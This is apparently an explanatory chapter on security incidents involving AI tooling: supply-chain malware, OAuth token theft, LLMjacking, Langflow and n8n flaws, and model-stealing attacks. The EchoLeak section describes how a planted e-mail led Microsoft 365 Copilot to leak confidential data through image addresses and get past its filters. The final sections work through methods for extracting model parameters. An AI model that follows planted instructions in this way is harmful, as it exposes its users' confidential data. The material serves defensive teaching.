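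The malicious code searched the computer for cloud credentials, database passwords, keys used to log in to other machines, and environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts. Developers commonly put API keys in them. The code encrypted what it found and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, an address that looks official but did not belong to LiteLLM. One of the two versions also installed a file that Python runs every time it starts, so it could steal credentials even if nobody used LiteLLM.

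LiteLLM says the compromised versions were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* puts the quarantine at 13:38, about three hours after the upload. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the package before 16:00 to check, and that is the safer cutoff to use. It is unclear how many keys the attacker collected, and LiteLLM tells affected users to replace every credential on the machine.

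Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the program with everything it needs, were not affected because the image pins its packages. Pinning means specifying the exact version to install. Programmers who installed "litellm" that morning without specifying a version got the newest release, which contained malware. Pinning version 1.82.6 would have prevented this, but a pinned package also misses security fixes until somebody updates the version number.

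A related control is refusing any package version that is only a few hours or days old, since researchers often catch malicious versions quickly. OpenAI was introducing this rule in May 2026 when attackers tampered with TanStack, a widely used set of packages for web applications. Two employees' computers that had not yet received the new settings downloaded the malware. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) states that the settings would have prevented the download. The attacker took a limited amount of credential material from internal code repositories that the two employees could open. OpenAI found no evidence of access to user data, production systems or intellectual property, and no sign that anyone had used the stolen credentials. But the repositories also held the certificates that computers use to verify that an app comes from OpenAI. OpenAI replaced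 the certificates, and Mac users had to update their OpenAI apps by 12 June.

### An add-on with too much access

Context.ai released its AI Office Suite in June 2025. It let individual users build documents and presentations with AI agents, which could also act in the users' other accounts. Context.ai stored OAuth tokens to give the agents this access. An employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, signed up with a work account and clicked "Allow All".

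Trend Micro traces the intrusion to password-stealing malware that infected Context.ai in about February 2026. In March, Context.ai discovered an intruder in its AWS environment. It hired investigators, warned one customer and shut the environment down. It learned only in April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' tokens, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026).

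Meanwhile the attacker had used the Vercel employee's token to take over the employee's Google work account, and through it the employee's Vercel account. From there he moved into Vercel's internal systems and decrypted customers' environment variables. Vercel (2026) calls these variables "non-sensitive", meaning that customers had not marked them as sensitive, a setting that prevents a variable from being read back later. Some customers had left API keys and database passwords unmarked, so Vercel told them to treat such values as exposed and replace them. The attacker reached the variables of a limited subset of customers, and Vercel later found a small number of further accounts. Vercel also confirmed that nobody had tampered with the packages it publishes, which would have been much worse because other companies build their websites with them.

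Context.ai points out that Vercel's settings allowed one employee to grant such broad permissions, and Vercel points out that the attack began at Context.ai. Each company could have limited the damage. Vercel could have required an administrator's approval before any outside application received access to a work account, though this would have somewhat delayed employees who wanted to try new tools. Context.ai could have revoked every token it had stored as soon as it found the intruder. Shutting down a server doesn't cancel tokens already copied from it, and Google still accepts them until they expire or someone revokes them. Whether revoking the tokens in March would have protected Vercel depends on when the attacker first used the employee's token.

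### Theft and resale of API keys

Keys for model APIs turn up in many of the places described so far. DeepSeek's open database contained some, and the LiteLLM malware and the Vercel intruder both targeted the variables where developers keep them. Programmers also accidentally publish keys in code they share or in phone apps that anyone can unpack. Automation servers often store many keys.

A thief can easily make money from stolen keys by setting up a reverse proxy, a server that holds a pool of them and gives each paying customer a login. When a customer sends a request, the proxy forwards it to the model with one of the keys and passes the answer back, so the customer never sees the key. If a key's owner cancels it, the proxy switches to another. Some customers want cheap access or a way around a ban, and some want answers in bulk to train their own models.

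The cloud-security company Sysdig named this kind of theft "LLMjacking" in May 2024, after watching intruders use stolen cloud credentials to reach hosted models. It estimated that an intruder could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day by running Anthropic's Claude 2 at the account's limits. Later that year it raised the figure to more than $100,000 a day for newer, more expensive models. Both figures are worst cases calculated from prices and usage limits, not estimates of what a typical victim loses.

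The developer bills the owner of a stolen key for whatever the thief uses. If Larkfield's 500 conversations a day cost 2 cents each, it pays $10 a day. A thief who uses $2,000 of computing over a weekend costs Larkfield as much as 200 days of customer support. Larkfield may persuade the developer to waive the charge, but it can't count on that.

Abuse committed with stolen credentials may also be recorded under the owner's name. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the members of a network it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, they collected credentials that its customers had exposed publicly, used them to get into AI services, changed what the services could do, and resold the access along with instructions for producing harmful material, including sexual images of celebrities. In February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

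A spending cap is the simplest protection against a large bill. With a cap of $30 a day, Larkfield's thief could have run up at most $60 in charges over the weekend. However, once he reached the day's cap, the assistant would have stopped answering genuine customers too. A cap works best with an alert that reaches someone who can cancel the key, even on a Saturday. Credentials that expire within hours do more to prevent resale, because a reseller needs keys that keep working. However, these credentials take more effort to set up than a key that a programmer can paste into a file.

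### The Binance theft

In late October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. In its first explanation, the *Security Incident Update* of 30 October, Binance said it suspected that the attacker had compromised an engineer's laptop, used it to reach a service container (packaged software running on Binance's servers) and submitted withdrawals from there. Binance had found no sign that anyone had stolen the private keys that control its wallets. The attacker seems to have made Binance's own systems send the money. By the time of the update, Binance and its partners had frozen about $3 billion, and Binance promised to cover all losses itself.

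A fuller account followed on 3 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that the attacker's methods included a fake interview, a tampered developer tool and an internal AI tool. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* dates the start of the operation to June and attributes the theft to North Korean hackers. The hackers compromised two engineers' computers, using the fake interview and software hidden in an advertisement, and stole the money through a third engineer's computer. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn credentials linked to the engineers.

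On 20 October, the attacker used the AI tool to help reach two more engineers' computers. Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that this was the only new element in the attack. The rest was a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad. "None of it required a model," he said. He thinks security experts have spent years asking what hackers can do with AI but have rarely asked what hackers can do with the AI tools a company already runs.

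Segal's list is convincing because most of it would fit the other cases in this section. It is harder to judge how new the use of the AI tool is, because it is unclear from his description whether the attacker tricked the tool with planted text or took over an account that was allowed to use it. If the attacker took over an account, the step is similar to intruders' long-standing use of companies' own remote-administration software to move between computers. An AI tool makes this worse if it can reach more machines than any single engineer can, or if it carries out a plainly worded request that a human colleague would have questioned.

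A company can limit that step by giving the tool only its user's permissions and requiring a second person's approval before it changes anything on someone else's computer. These controls make the tool slower and less useful, which is presumably why companies hesitate to adopt them. The size of the loss depended more on the deployment permission. If the engineer's computer had been unable to reach the software that submits withdrawals, the attacker would have needed another way to get the money.

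Segal's advice about interviews is easier to follow. Coding interviews normally involve running unfamiliar code, so he doubts that employees can learn to recognise a fake one. He recommends running such code in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards. Cybore sells a system that detects suspicious activity in video calls, but following this advice doesn't require buying it. He also wants companies to promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports falling for a fake interview. An employee who suspects that an interview infected his work laptop can't report it without admitting that he was looking for another job, so without that promise he may keep quiet.

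## Break-ins through workflow and automation tools

A workflow tool stores many credentials in one place. Suppose Nadia, who works in Larkfield's marketing department, wants to spend less time on complaints. She rents a small server, installs a free workflow tool and draws the task as a chain of boxes. The first box receives a complaint from a web form, the next asks a model to summarise it, and later ones look up the order, issue a refund and send an e-mail. Where no ready-made box fits, she can write a few lines of code. For each connected service she pastes in a key or clicks "Allow", and the tool stores the credential. Customers have to reach the form, so she puts the server on the internet, and nobody in the IT department knows it exists.

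This server is a better target for an intruder than most of Larkfield's computers because it is built to run code that its users write, and it holds keys to the mailbox, the order system, the payment processor and the model. Cyera's *What Ni8mare Teaches Security Leaders About ShadowAI and Modern Risk* (2026) makes this point about n8n, a popular workflow tool, and says that many organisations probably run public n8n servers without knowing it. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) describes the users of Langflow, a similar tool for building AI agents, as mostly developers and platform engineers. Their servers often start as internal prototypes and later get a public address. Both companies sell security products, and neither measured how often servers are exposed in these ways, but the number of outdated servers that scanners find on the internet is consistent with their accounts.

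### How a break-in proceeds

The attacker first looks for an endpoint, an address on the server that accepts requests from other programs. Most endpoints require a login. Some are open on purpose, as Nadia's complaint form has to be, and others are open because a programmer forgot to add the login check.

Next, the attacker tries to turn that endpoint into remote code execution, which means running his own program on someone else's server. This takes some ingenuity in most software, because it was never meant to run a stranger's code. But a workflow tool already has features for running code, so a missing login check can be enough.

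His program then has the same permissions as the tool. It can read the tool's credentials, whether they are stored in a file, a database or environment variables, and send them to him. He uses them to enter the connected systems, where his requests look like those of Nadia's workflow.

### Langflow

Langflow is free, open-source software with a visual interface much like the one Nadia used. The security company Horizon3.ai found Langflow's best-known flaw, which is listed in the public CVE list as CVE-2025-3248. *Unsafe at Any Speed* (Sunkavally, 2025), by one of the company's researchers, describes the discovery.

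Langflow had an endpoint that checked whether user-written code was valid, without requiring a login. It was supposed to examine function definitions without running the functions. However, Python runs some parts of a definition as soon as it processes the definition, so a stranger could submit code for checking and have the server run it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, classes the flaw as missing authentication for a critical function and gives it a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

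Horizon3.ai reported the flaw on 22 February 2025. Langflow's developers merged a fix on 5 March and released it in version 1.3.0 on 31 March. The CVE entry appeared on 7 April, and two days later somebody published working attack code. In May, about a month after the CVE entry, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Federal civilian agencies must fix anything in that catalogue by a set date, according to ClearanceJobs.

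Sunkavally, citing the internet-scanning company Censys, reported that more than 500 Langflow servers were visible on the internet. That was a small number, and it included servers whether or not they still had the flaw.

The repair put the endpoint behind a login, but Langflow still lets every logged-in user run code on the server without a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach. This design is why the missing login was so dangerous. Because logged-in users can already run code, Sunkavally doubts several earlier reports of "critical" Langflow flaws. Those reports seem to assume that the attacker is logged in or that the owner has switched logins off.

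A similar flaw, CVE-2026-33017, came to light in March 2026. Langflow lets users publish a workflow so that visitors can run it without an account. According to GitLab's copy of the advisory, the endpoint for these public workflows also accepted a replacement workflow from the visitor, including any code in it. Requiring a login, as the 2025 fix did, would have defeated the feature's purpose. The server should instead have run only the workflow that the owner had saved.

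Langflow published its advisory at 20:05 UTC on 17 March. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) records the first attack 20 hours later, at 16:04 the next day. Nobody had yet published attack code on GitHub, but the advisory contained enough detail to build an attack. Sysdig observed these attacks on honeypots, decoy servers it had set up with the flawed version of Langflow. Within 48 hours, requests had arrived from six internet addresses. Most only tested whether the flaw worked. The most thorough attacker copied the environment variables, looked for databases and configuration files, and read the files that held the application's secrets. On a real Langflow server, those secrets would typically include keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or Amazon's cloud.

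The requests came from six addresses but probably fewer than six attackers. Sysdig thinks one person probably sent the first four sets of requests, and the last two addresses sent the data they stole to the same server. The decoys show how fast attackers moved and what they wanted, but not how many real companies they stole from. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 25 March, according to SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list*.

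Langflow 1.9.2 later closed another way to supply code through the public-workflow endpoint, described in OSV's *CVE-2026-48519*. In September, *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks on another flaw that let strangers run code. By the end of October, CISA's catalogue contained six Langflow flaws. Fixing one endpoint at a time has not made Langflow safe to leave open to the internet, because it runs code on request and almost any mistake in its login checks lets a stranger use it.

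### n8n

An attack through the worst recent flaw in n8n, CVE-2026-21858, begins with reading files. Cyera discovered the flaw and named it "Ni8mare". According to n8n's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-v4pr-fm98-w9pg* (2026), certain workflows with web forms could give an outsider access to files on the server without a login. The server did not properly check what kind of data a visitor had submitted, so it could treat the visitor's text as its own record of an uploaded file. The advisory rates the flaw's severity at 10.0, the maximum.

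Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026) explains that an attacker who can read files may be able to use their contents to forge an administrator's session, so that the server treats him as logged in. He can then run commands through a second flaw that only logged-in users can exploit. Rapid7 lists four such flaws. One of them, CVE-2025-68613, has a severity score of 8.8 and looks less urgent on its own because it requires an account.

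n8n released the repair, version 1.121.0, on 18 November 2025 and published the advisory on 7 January 2026. The delay gave users seven weeks to update before most attackers knew what to look for. Many did not. Shadowserver, a non-profit group that scans the internet for insecure machines, found more than 105,000 vulnerable servers among over 230,000 soon after the announcement, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That is 46%. A later count, in TechRadar's *Thousands of n8n instances under threat from top security issue*, was down to nearly 60,000, so publicity seems to have achieved in a short time what the quiet release had not.

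Attack code was public on the day of the announcement, and the security company VulnCheck listed the flaw as exploited two days later, on 9 January. Shadowserver's decoys first recorded attempts on 27 January, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-21858 (GCVE-0-2026-21858)* (2026), a page in the database of Luxembourg's computer-incident centre. The 18-day gap probably reflects where each group has its decoys.

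CISA's catalogue did not include the flaw in July 2026, the latest date CIRCL gives. On 11 March, CISA had added CVE-2025-68613, the related flaw that requires an account. SC Media's *CISA adds n8n RCE flaw to list of known exploited vulnerabilities* reports that federal agencies had two weeks to repair it. In *n8n Should Have More Than One CISA KEV Entry*, VulnCheck's Baines objects that listing only this flaw hides the danger. Reports link attacks on CVE-2025-68613 to MuddyWater, an Iranian state group that scans for many flaws at once. Baines doubts that such a group would have a valid account on each server, and infers that it uses Ni8mare to get past the login. VulnCheck has an interest in finding gaps in CISA's catalogue, because it offers a free rival and advertises its other products alongside it. The inference is still reasonable, and a company that relied only on CISA's list could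 have put off an urgent update.

### What a severity score measures

The scores of 9.8 and 10.0 come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10 based on eight judgements about it. CIRCL lists the judgements behind the 10.0 score.

| Question | Answer for the n8n flaw |
|---|---|
| Where can the attacker be? | Anywhere on the network |
| How complex is the attack? | Low complexity |
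| What account does he need? | None |
| Does a user have to do anything? | No |
| Can the harm go beyond the flawed software? | Yes |
| How badly could it expose information? | High |
| How badly could it let him alter information? | High |
| How badly could it interrupt the service? | Not at all |

The first four answers produce an exploitability score of 3.9, and the last four an impact score of 5.8. Because the harm can spread beyond n8n, the formula multiplies their sum, 9.7, by 1.08. The result, about 10.4, is capped at 10. If the scorers had decided that the harm stayed inside n8n, the score would have been 9.1. A difference of a few tenths between two critical flaws is therefore a poor guide to which to repair first.

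None of the eight questions covers how many servers have the flaw, whether anyone is attacking them or what a particular server holds. Under the scoring rules, the scorer also assumes that the software is set up in the way the attack requires. For n8n, most of the uncertainty about the real danger is over whether servers are set up that way, and the score doesn't reflect it.

### Why an exposed server may not be a breached one

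CyberScoop's *Researchers rush to warn defenders of max-severity defect in n8n* reports Cyera's estimate that the flaw affected about 100,000 servers. Censys counted 26,512 n8n hosts on the internet, fewer than the number Shadowserver considered vulnerable. Scanners identify software in different ways and may count machines, addresses or web names, so their totals are better for following a trend than for comparing scanners.

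The difference is larger when the attack's other requirements are counted. *The Ni8mare Test* (King, 2026), from Horizon3.ai, explains that the server must have a form that strangers can open and that the attacker needs a way to get the file's contents back. One public demonstration used a chatbot that could read files. King found more than 70,000 n8n servers on the internet, but only 76 of them, about one in 900, showed the chatbot component. None of Horizon3.ai's customers had an exploitable set-up, even those running a vulnerable version. King concluded that users should update n8n but that most need not make it their top priority.

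The 76 does not include everyone at risk. King acknowledges that a file could leak by other routes, and his search would miss a chatbot whose page looked different. In March 2026, Baines found more than 14,000 servers that still had CVE-2025-68613. Their owners had neglected updates, but the servers did not necessarily have a suitable form. The number of servers that an outsider could have taken over is somewhere between these figures, and nobody has published a good estimate.

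Counts of attack attempts can also overstate the number of attackers and break-ins. In August 2026, CrowdSec recorded requests from 275 addresses that tried to read files from Langflow servers through a flaw in the feature that displays profile pictures. CrowdSec could not confirm that any succeeded. More than 60% of the addresses it examined belonged to Amazon's data centres in Dublin, so a single attacker may have rented many of them. To establish a breach, an investigator needs evidence from the server itself, such as a log entry showing that it returned the file, or the later use of a key stored only there.

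### Personal agents and tool connectors

A personal agent also combines account access with the ability to run commands, but on one person's computer. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread quickly in early 2026, takes instructions through messaging apps and can read files, browse the web and run commands for its user. It needs access to the user's accounts to be useful. An attacker who reached its control page without logging in would control an assistant already connected to the victim's mail and files, and a home user has no security team to notice the break-in.

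Agents and chatbots increasingly connect to other programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format in which a server lists the tools it offers and an AI application calls them. Larkfield might run an MCP server with one tool that looks up orders and another that issues refunds. The protocol saves programmers from writing a separate connection for each pair of programs, but each server is one more endpoint that needs a login check.

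Langflow can offer its workflows as MCP tools. In October 2026 IBM, which handles reports of Langflow flaws, announced two more with severity scores of 9.8. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) quotes IBM as saying that an unauthenticated attacker could exploit one of the flaws in IBM's bulletin through the MCP tool listing. A module for Metasploit, a widely used security testing toolkit, connects to a Langflow server's MCP endpoint without credentials and lists its tools. The module does not run any commands, but an attacker can learn from the list what the server is connected to.

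The same article describes a setting that logs every visitor in as a superuser, with no password. A warning in Langflow's code states that the setting is only for development, yet it was on by default in version 1.12.8. Version 1.13.0 fixes the flaws and turns the setting off. IBM's bulletin does not state whether servers where the setting was already off were vulnerable. As of 30 October, neither of the flaws rated 9.8 was in CISA's catalogue.

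The flaws so far are missing login checks, unsafe defaults and badly checked file names. These are conventional flaws in software that happens to serve AI. Skilled attackers already knew them in 2010, but would have found the next case less familiar.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using an employee's e-mails, files and chats. In June 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack that could make Copilot leak this data. The attacker only needed to send the employee an e-mail.

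The e-mail contained planted instructions, a case of prompt injection. They had no effect when the e-mail arrived. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot would search the mailbox for relevant material and place the attacker's e-mail in the prompt beside confidential documents. The model would then follow the planted instructions to put confidential information into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser would load the image automatically, and its request for the image would deliver the information to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

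Microsoft had several defences, but each could be bypassed. The attacker could get past a filter for planted instructions by wording the e-mail as advice to a human reader. Copilot removed links to outside websites but missed some link formats. The page accepted images only from approved addresses, but some of these belonged to Microsoft services that would fetch an outside address on a visitor's behalf, and so could pass the information on.

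Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, but it is not known to have been used in a theft. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before the announcement and said no customers had been affected.

Conventional measures could block the last step of this attack. The application can refuse to load any image whose address the model has written, or remove from the approved list every service that forwards requests. Programmers can test such a rule completely because it does not depend on the content of the e-mail. Users would lose some images in their answers, but most would hardly miss them.

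These measures would not stop the model from following instructions in a stranger's e-mail. Even with the image route closed, planted text could make Copilot give the employee false payment details or misuse any other tool it had. A filter for planted instructions makes this less likely, but it relies on wording, and an attacker can try new wording until something gets through. Limiting what Copilot can reach while outside text is in the prompt is safer. If Copilot could not open confidential files when answering from a stranger's e-mail, it would have little to leak, but it would also be less useful to an employee who wanted to compare a supplier's offer with last year's contract.

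### Controls and their limits

Isolation means running users' code in a place where it can do little harm, such as a separate virtual machine with no access to the company network. It protects the rest of the server only if the barrier holds. The N8scape flaw, which had a severity score of 9.9, let logged-in users escape from n8n's sandbox for Python code. A barrier that the operating system or a separate machine enforces is generally harder to cross than one built into the application. Even perfect isolation doesn't protect the credentials that a workflow needs, because code that sends Nadia's e-mails must be able to use the mail token.

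Keeping secrets apart from the tool helps with that. The intruders in Sysdig's decoys searched the environment variables and configuration files, where most people leave their keys. A secrets manager, a separate service that hands out credentials on request, would have kept the keys out of both places. An intruder who controls the tool can still request any credential the tool is allowed to use, but the requests appear in a log outside his control, and the manager can issue credentials that expire within minutes. In a stricter arrangement, the tool never receives the credential and instead sends its request through a gateway, which adds the key and passes the request on. The intruder can then misuse the connection while he is inside, but he cannot steal or sell the key. The gateway is another program to maintain, and Nadia would not have built one for a marketing project.

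Least privilege means giving each credential only the permissions its task requires. Larkfield could give the workflow a payment token that issues refunds of at most $100 and no more than 30 a day, which would limit a thief to $3,000 a day. A token with full access to the payment account would let the thief take the whole balance. But if a bad shipment led to more than 30 refund requests in a day, the remaining customers would have to wait for a human. Least privilege is the only one of these controls that also limits the damage from prompt injection, because the token's limits apply whether an intruder or a deceived model sends the request.

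The usual advice is to update quickly, but Sysdig cites a median of about 20 days for organisations to install a repair, and attackers needed only 20 hours for Langflow. By contrast, CrowdSec saw no attempts on the profile-picture flaw until August, five months after its advisory and five weeks after somebody published a ready-made scanning template. An owner can't know in advance how soon attackers will try a new flaw. Routine updating protected n8n users who kept up with it, because the repair was available weeks before the flaw was announced. But an update can also leave flaws in place. Langflow released versions 1.12.8 and 1.13.0 on the same day in October, and anyone who chose 1.12.8 still had both critical flaws.

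An owner who updates late must also deal with what an intruder may already have taken. Through the profile-picture flaw, an outsider could read the key Langflow uses to sign login tokens and then forge a valid token for any account, so CrowdSec tells owners to replace that key after updating. Cyera goes further for n8n and advises owners of a public, vulnerable server to assume a break-in, rebuild the server and replace every credential it held. This work is unnecessary for the many servers that have no form suited to the attack, and replacing keys can break dozens of workflows, but an owner who kept no logs has no easier way to be sure the server is secure.

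Keeping the tool off the public internet would have prevented most of these attacks, whichever flaw they exploited. Sunkavally, Sysdig and Cyera recommend placing it behind a private network or a company login. Larkfield's complaint form still has to be public, but it can run on a separate server that accepts a few fields of text and passes them to the workflow tool on the private network. Nadia's colleagues would have to log in before editing a workflow from home. Cyera advises searching for forgotten installations first, because a company can't protect a server it doesn't know it has.

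## Calculating a model's parameters from its answers

An intruder who takes everything on Nadia's workflow server still does not have the language model's weights. But the developer's machines use the weights to calculate every answer, so a customer who receives enough detailed answers can sometimes work backwards to the weights. Researchers have recovered every parameter of some small models this way, but only one layer of commercial language models.

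### Solving a small model as a set of equations

The simplest case is logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no questions such as whether an e-mail is spam. Suppose Larkfield pays for a model of this kind to decide whether a person should check a refund request. The model takes two numbers, the amount requested in hundreds of dollars (x₁) and the age of the customer's account in years (x₂). It multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant b and turns the sum into a probability p:

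p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A thief can undo it with a natural logarithm:

log(p/(1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The attacker can work out the left side of the equation from the model's answer, and he chose x₁ and x₂ himself. Each answer therefore gives him a linear equation in three unknowns, which he can solve for with three suitable queries.

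| Query (x₁, x₂) | Answer p | log(p/(1 − p)) | Equal to |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.498 | b |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.498 | w₁ + b |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.498 | w₂ + b |

The first row gives b as 0.498. Subtracting it from the other two gives w₁ = 2.000 and w₂ = −0.996. The true values are 0.5, 2 and −1. The small errors arise because the answers have only three decimals. The thief can now calculate the model's answer to any request without paying for it. A fraudster would learn that a $100 request from a three-year-old account scores only 0.378 and will probably escape a check.

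*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed how widely this works. A model with d features has d weights and one constant, so an attacker needs d + 1 queries, provided that none of the resulting equations follows from the others. Calculating the parameters of the yes-or-no models tested in the paper took 41 queries on average and 113 at most.

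They also trained models in their own accounts on Amazon's and BigML's machine learning services, then attacked those models through the ordinary API. At Amazon, they copied a model that recognises handwritten digits with 650 queries, in 70 seconds and for 7 cents. A model that predicts people's income took 1,485 queries and 15 cents, partly because they first had to work out how Amazon converted the inputs. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. The price of a copy depends on the number of parameters, not on how much data the owner collected, so even a model that was expensive to train can be copied for very little money.

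BigML's decision trees needed another method because they give the attacker no equation to solve. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the amount is above $60, until it reaches an end point, or leaf, with a fixed answer and confidence score. But BigML reported the scores to five decimal places, and in a tree for credit decisions all but two of the 26 leaves had a distinctive answer and score. The team found the threshold in each test by changing one feature at a time and watching for the score to change. They recovered the whole tree with 1,150 queries in under eleven minutes.

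Small neural networks give equations that are not linear, so the attacker has a computer adjust guessed parameters until they reproduce the model's answers. For a network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original more than 99.9% of the time. A copy can also expose the training data. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to closely copy a face-recognition model, then used the copy on their own computer to reconstruct the faces of all 40 people in the training data. Doing this directly through the API would have taken around 800,000 queries.

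### Rounding or withholding the probabilities

A provider can respond by returning less precise answers. If Larkfield's refund model rounded its answers to two decimals, the same three queries would give parameters of 0.49, 1.95 and −0.98, which still make a usable copy, and an attacker could average out much of the error with more queries. In the 2016 experiments, rounding to four or five decimals did not affect the equation-solving attack, but rounding to two or three weakened it. Attacks on most of the decision trees were more sensitive, because rounding to three or four decimals gave many leaves the same score.

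The provider can go further and return only the label, "check" or "no check". Larkfield's model returns "check" when 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 is above zero. The thief sets the amount to zero and finds that a new account gets "check" and a one-year-old account gets "no check". He then repeatedly halves the interval between those ages, and after about ten queries he has located the switch at 0.5 years to within a thousandth of a year. With the amount at $100, he finds the switch at 2.5 years. A straight line through those two points separates the requests that get a check from those that don't, so he can predict every label. He can't recover the probabilities, because weights of 4 and −2 with a constant of 1 would produce the same labels but different probabilities.

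Tramèr and colleagues found that this kind of search took about 2,050 queries on average for yes-or-no models, 50 times as many as solving equations required. For models with several possible labels, a related method needed 26,000 queries on average and 65,000 at most. At Amazon's price of a hundredth of a cent per prediction, 65,000 queries would have cost $6.50. Small neural networks took more queries to copy. After 108,200 on average, the copies agreed with the originals on about 99% of test inputs, and the team doubted that copying would save an attacker money over paying for the service. Withholding probabilities therefore protects a small model only if each query is expensive or the provider notices tens of thousands of them.

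### The last layer of a language model

Large language models have billions of parameters in many layers, far too many to solve for in this way. Their last step, however, is even simpler than Larkfield's refund model. The earlier layers condense the prompt into a list of numbers, the hidden vector h. A matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, then turns h into logits, the raw scores the model gives every possible next token:

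z = Wh

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues exploited the difference in length between h and z. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's open model LLaMA, h has 4,096 numbers and z has 32,000. Only 4,096 of the 32,000 logits can therefore vary independently, and an outsider can detect this.

A toy model has five words in its vocabulary and two numbers in its hidden vector. A thief sends it three prompts and receives these logits.

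| Word | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| order | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| table | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| photo | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| sorry | −1 | 2 | 5 |

Each number for prompt C is twice the number for B, minus the number for A. If the hidden vector had more than two numbers, the column for C would almost never be a mixture of the columns for A and B. The thief sends more prompts, finds that every new column is also a mixture of those two, and concludes that the hidden vector has two numbers.

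The attacker can't spot such mixtures by eye in a table with thousands of columns, so he uses singular values. These measure how far the table's columns spread out in each independent direction, and a standard computer routine calculates them. For this table they are 15.1, 4.0 and 0, and the two values above zero correspond to the two hidden numbers. In a real model, rounding errors make the remaining values tiny rather than exactly zero, so the attacker looks for the point where the values drop sharply.

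Carlini and colleagues first tested this on six open models whose hidden sizes are public. Their estimates were within one of the correct size for five of them. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a listed hidden size of 768, while the attack found 757. On closer inspection, the model actually used only 757 dimensions.

The same columns also give the thief a copy of W with its columns mixed together. In the toy model, the hidden vectors for prompts A and B were (1, 2) and (3, 1), although the thief doesn't know this. Columns A and B together form the matrix WG, where G is the two-by-two matrix whose columns are those two vectors. The mixing loses no information because G is invertible, meaning that another matrix would undo it. But the thief can't work out G from the answers, since a model with the matrix WG and the hidden vectors G⁻¹h would return exactly the same logits.

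*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) explains how an attacker can remove part of this uncertainty. Modern models scale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer, so all hidden vectors lie on a sphere. W stretches this sphere into an ellipsoid, and the attacker can work out W up to a rotation by fitting an ellipsoid to the logits. The attacker cannot determine the rotation from any set of logits. Carlini and colleagues had already tried fitting the ellipsoid on a very small open model, but the amount of computation grows too quickly with the hidden size to be practical for large models.

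### Getting logits from a commercial API

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned logits for the whole vocabulary. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens. It also offered a setting called logit bias, which let customers add a number to the logits of chosen tokens, for example to stop the model from using a certain word.

The two features together let an attacker calculate the model's logits. A log-probability is the token's logit minus an amount that is the same for every token in that answer, so subtracting one log-probability from another gives the exact difference between the two logits. The attacker leaves the most likely token alone as a reference and boosts four other tokens enough to bring them into the top five. He then subtracts the boost to get their four logits relative to the reference. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens,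 he needs 25,000 queries to get all the logits for one prompt. Stealing only the hidden size takes fewer queries than stealing W, because he can use a smaller set of tokens, as long as it contains more tokens than the hidden vector has numbers.

With OpenAI's permission, the team attacked five of its models that were available on 1 January 2024.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole last layer |
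|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden sizes were correct. At its request, the team did not publish the two sizes for gpt-3.5-turbo, which customers were still using. The team also chose not to extract the last layer of the models for which the table gives an estimate, and deleted the data they had collected. For ada and babbage, they compared the recovered W with the real one after allowing for the unknown G, and the typical error in a weight was below 0.001.

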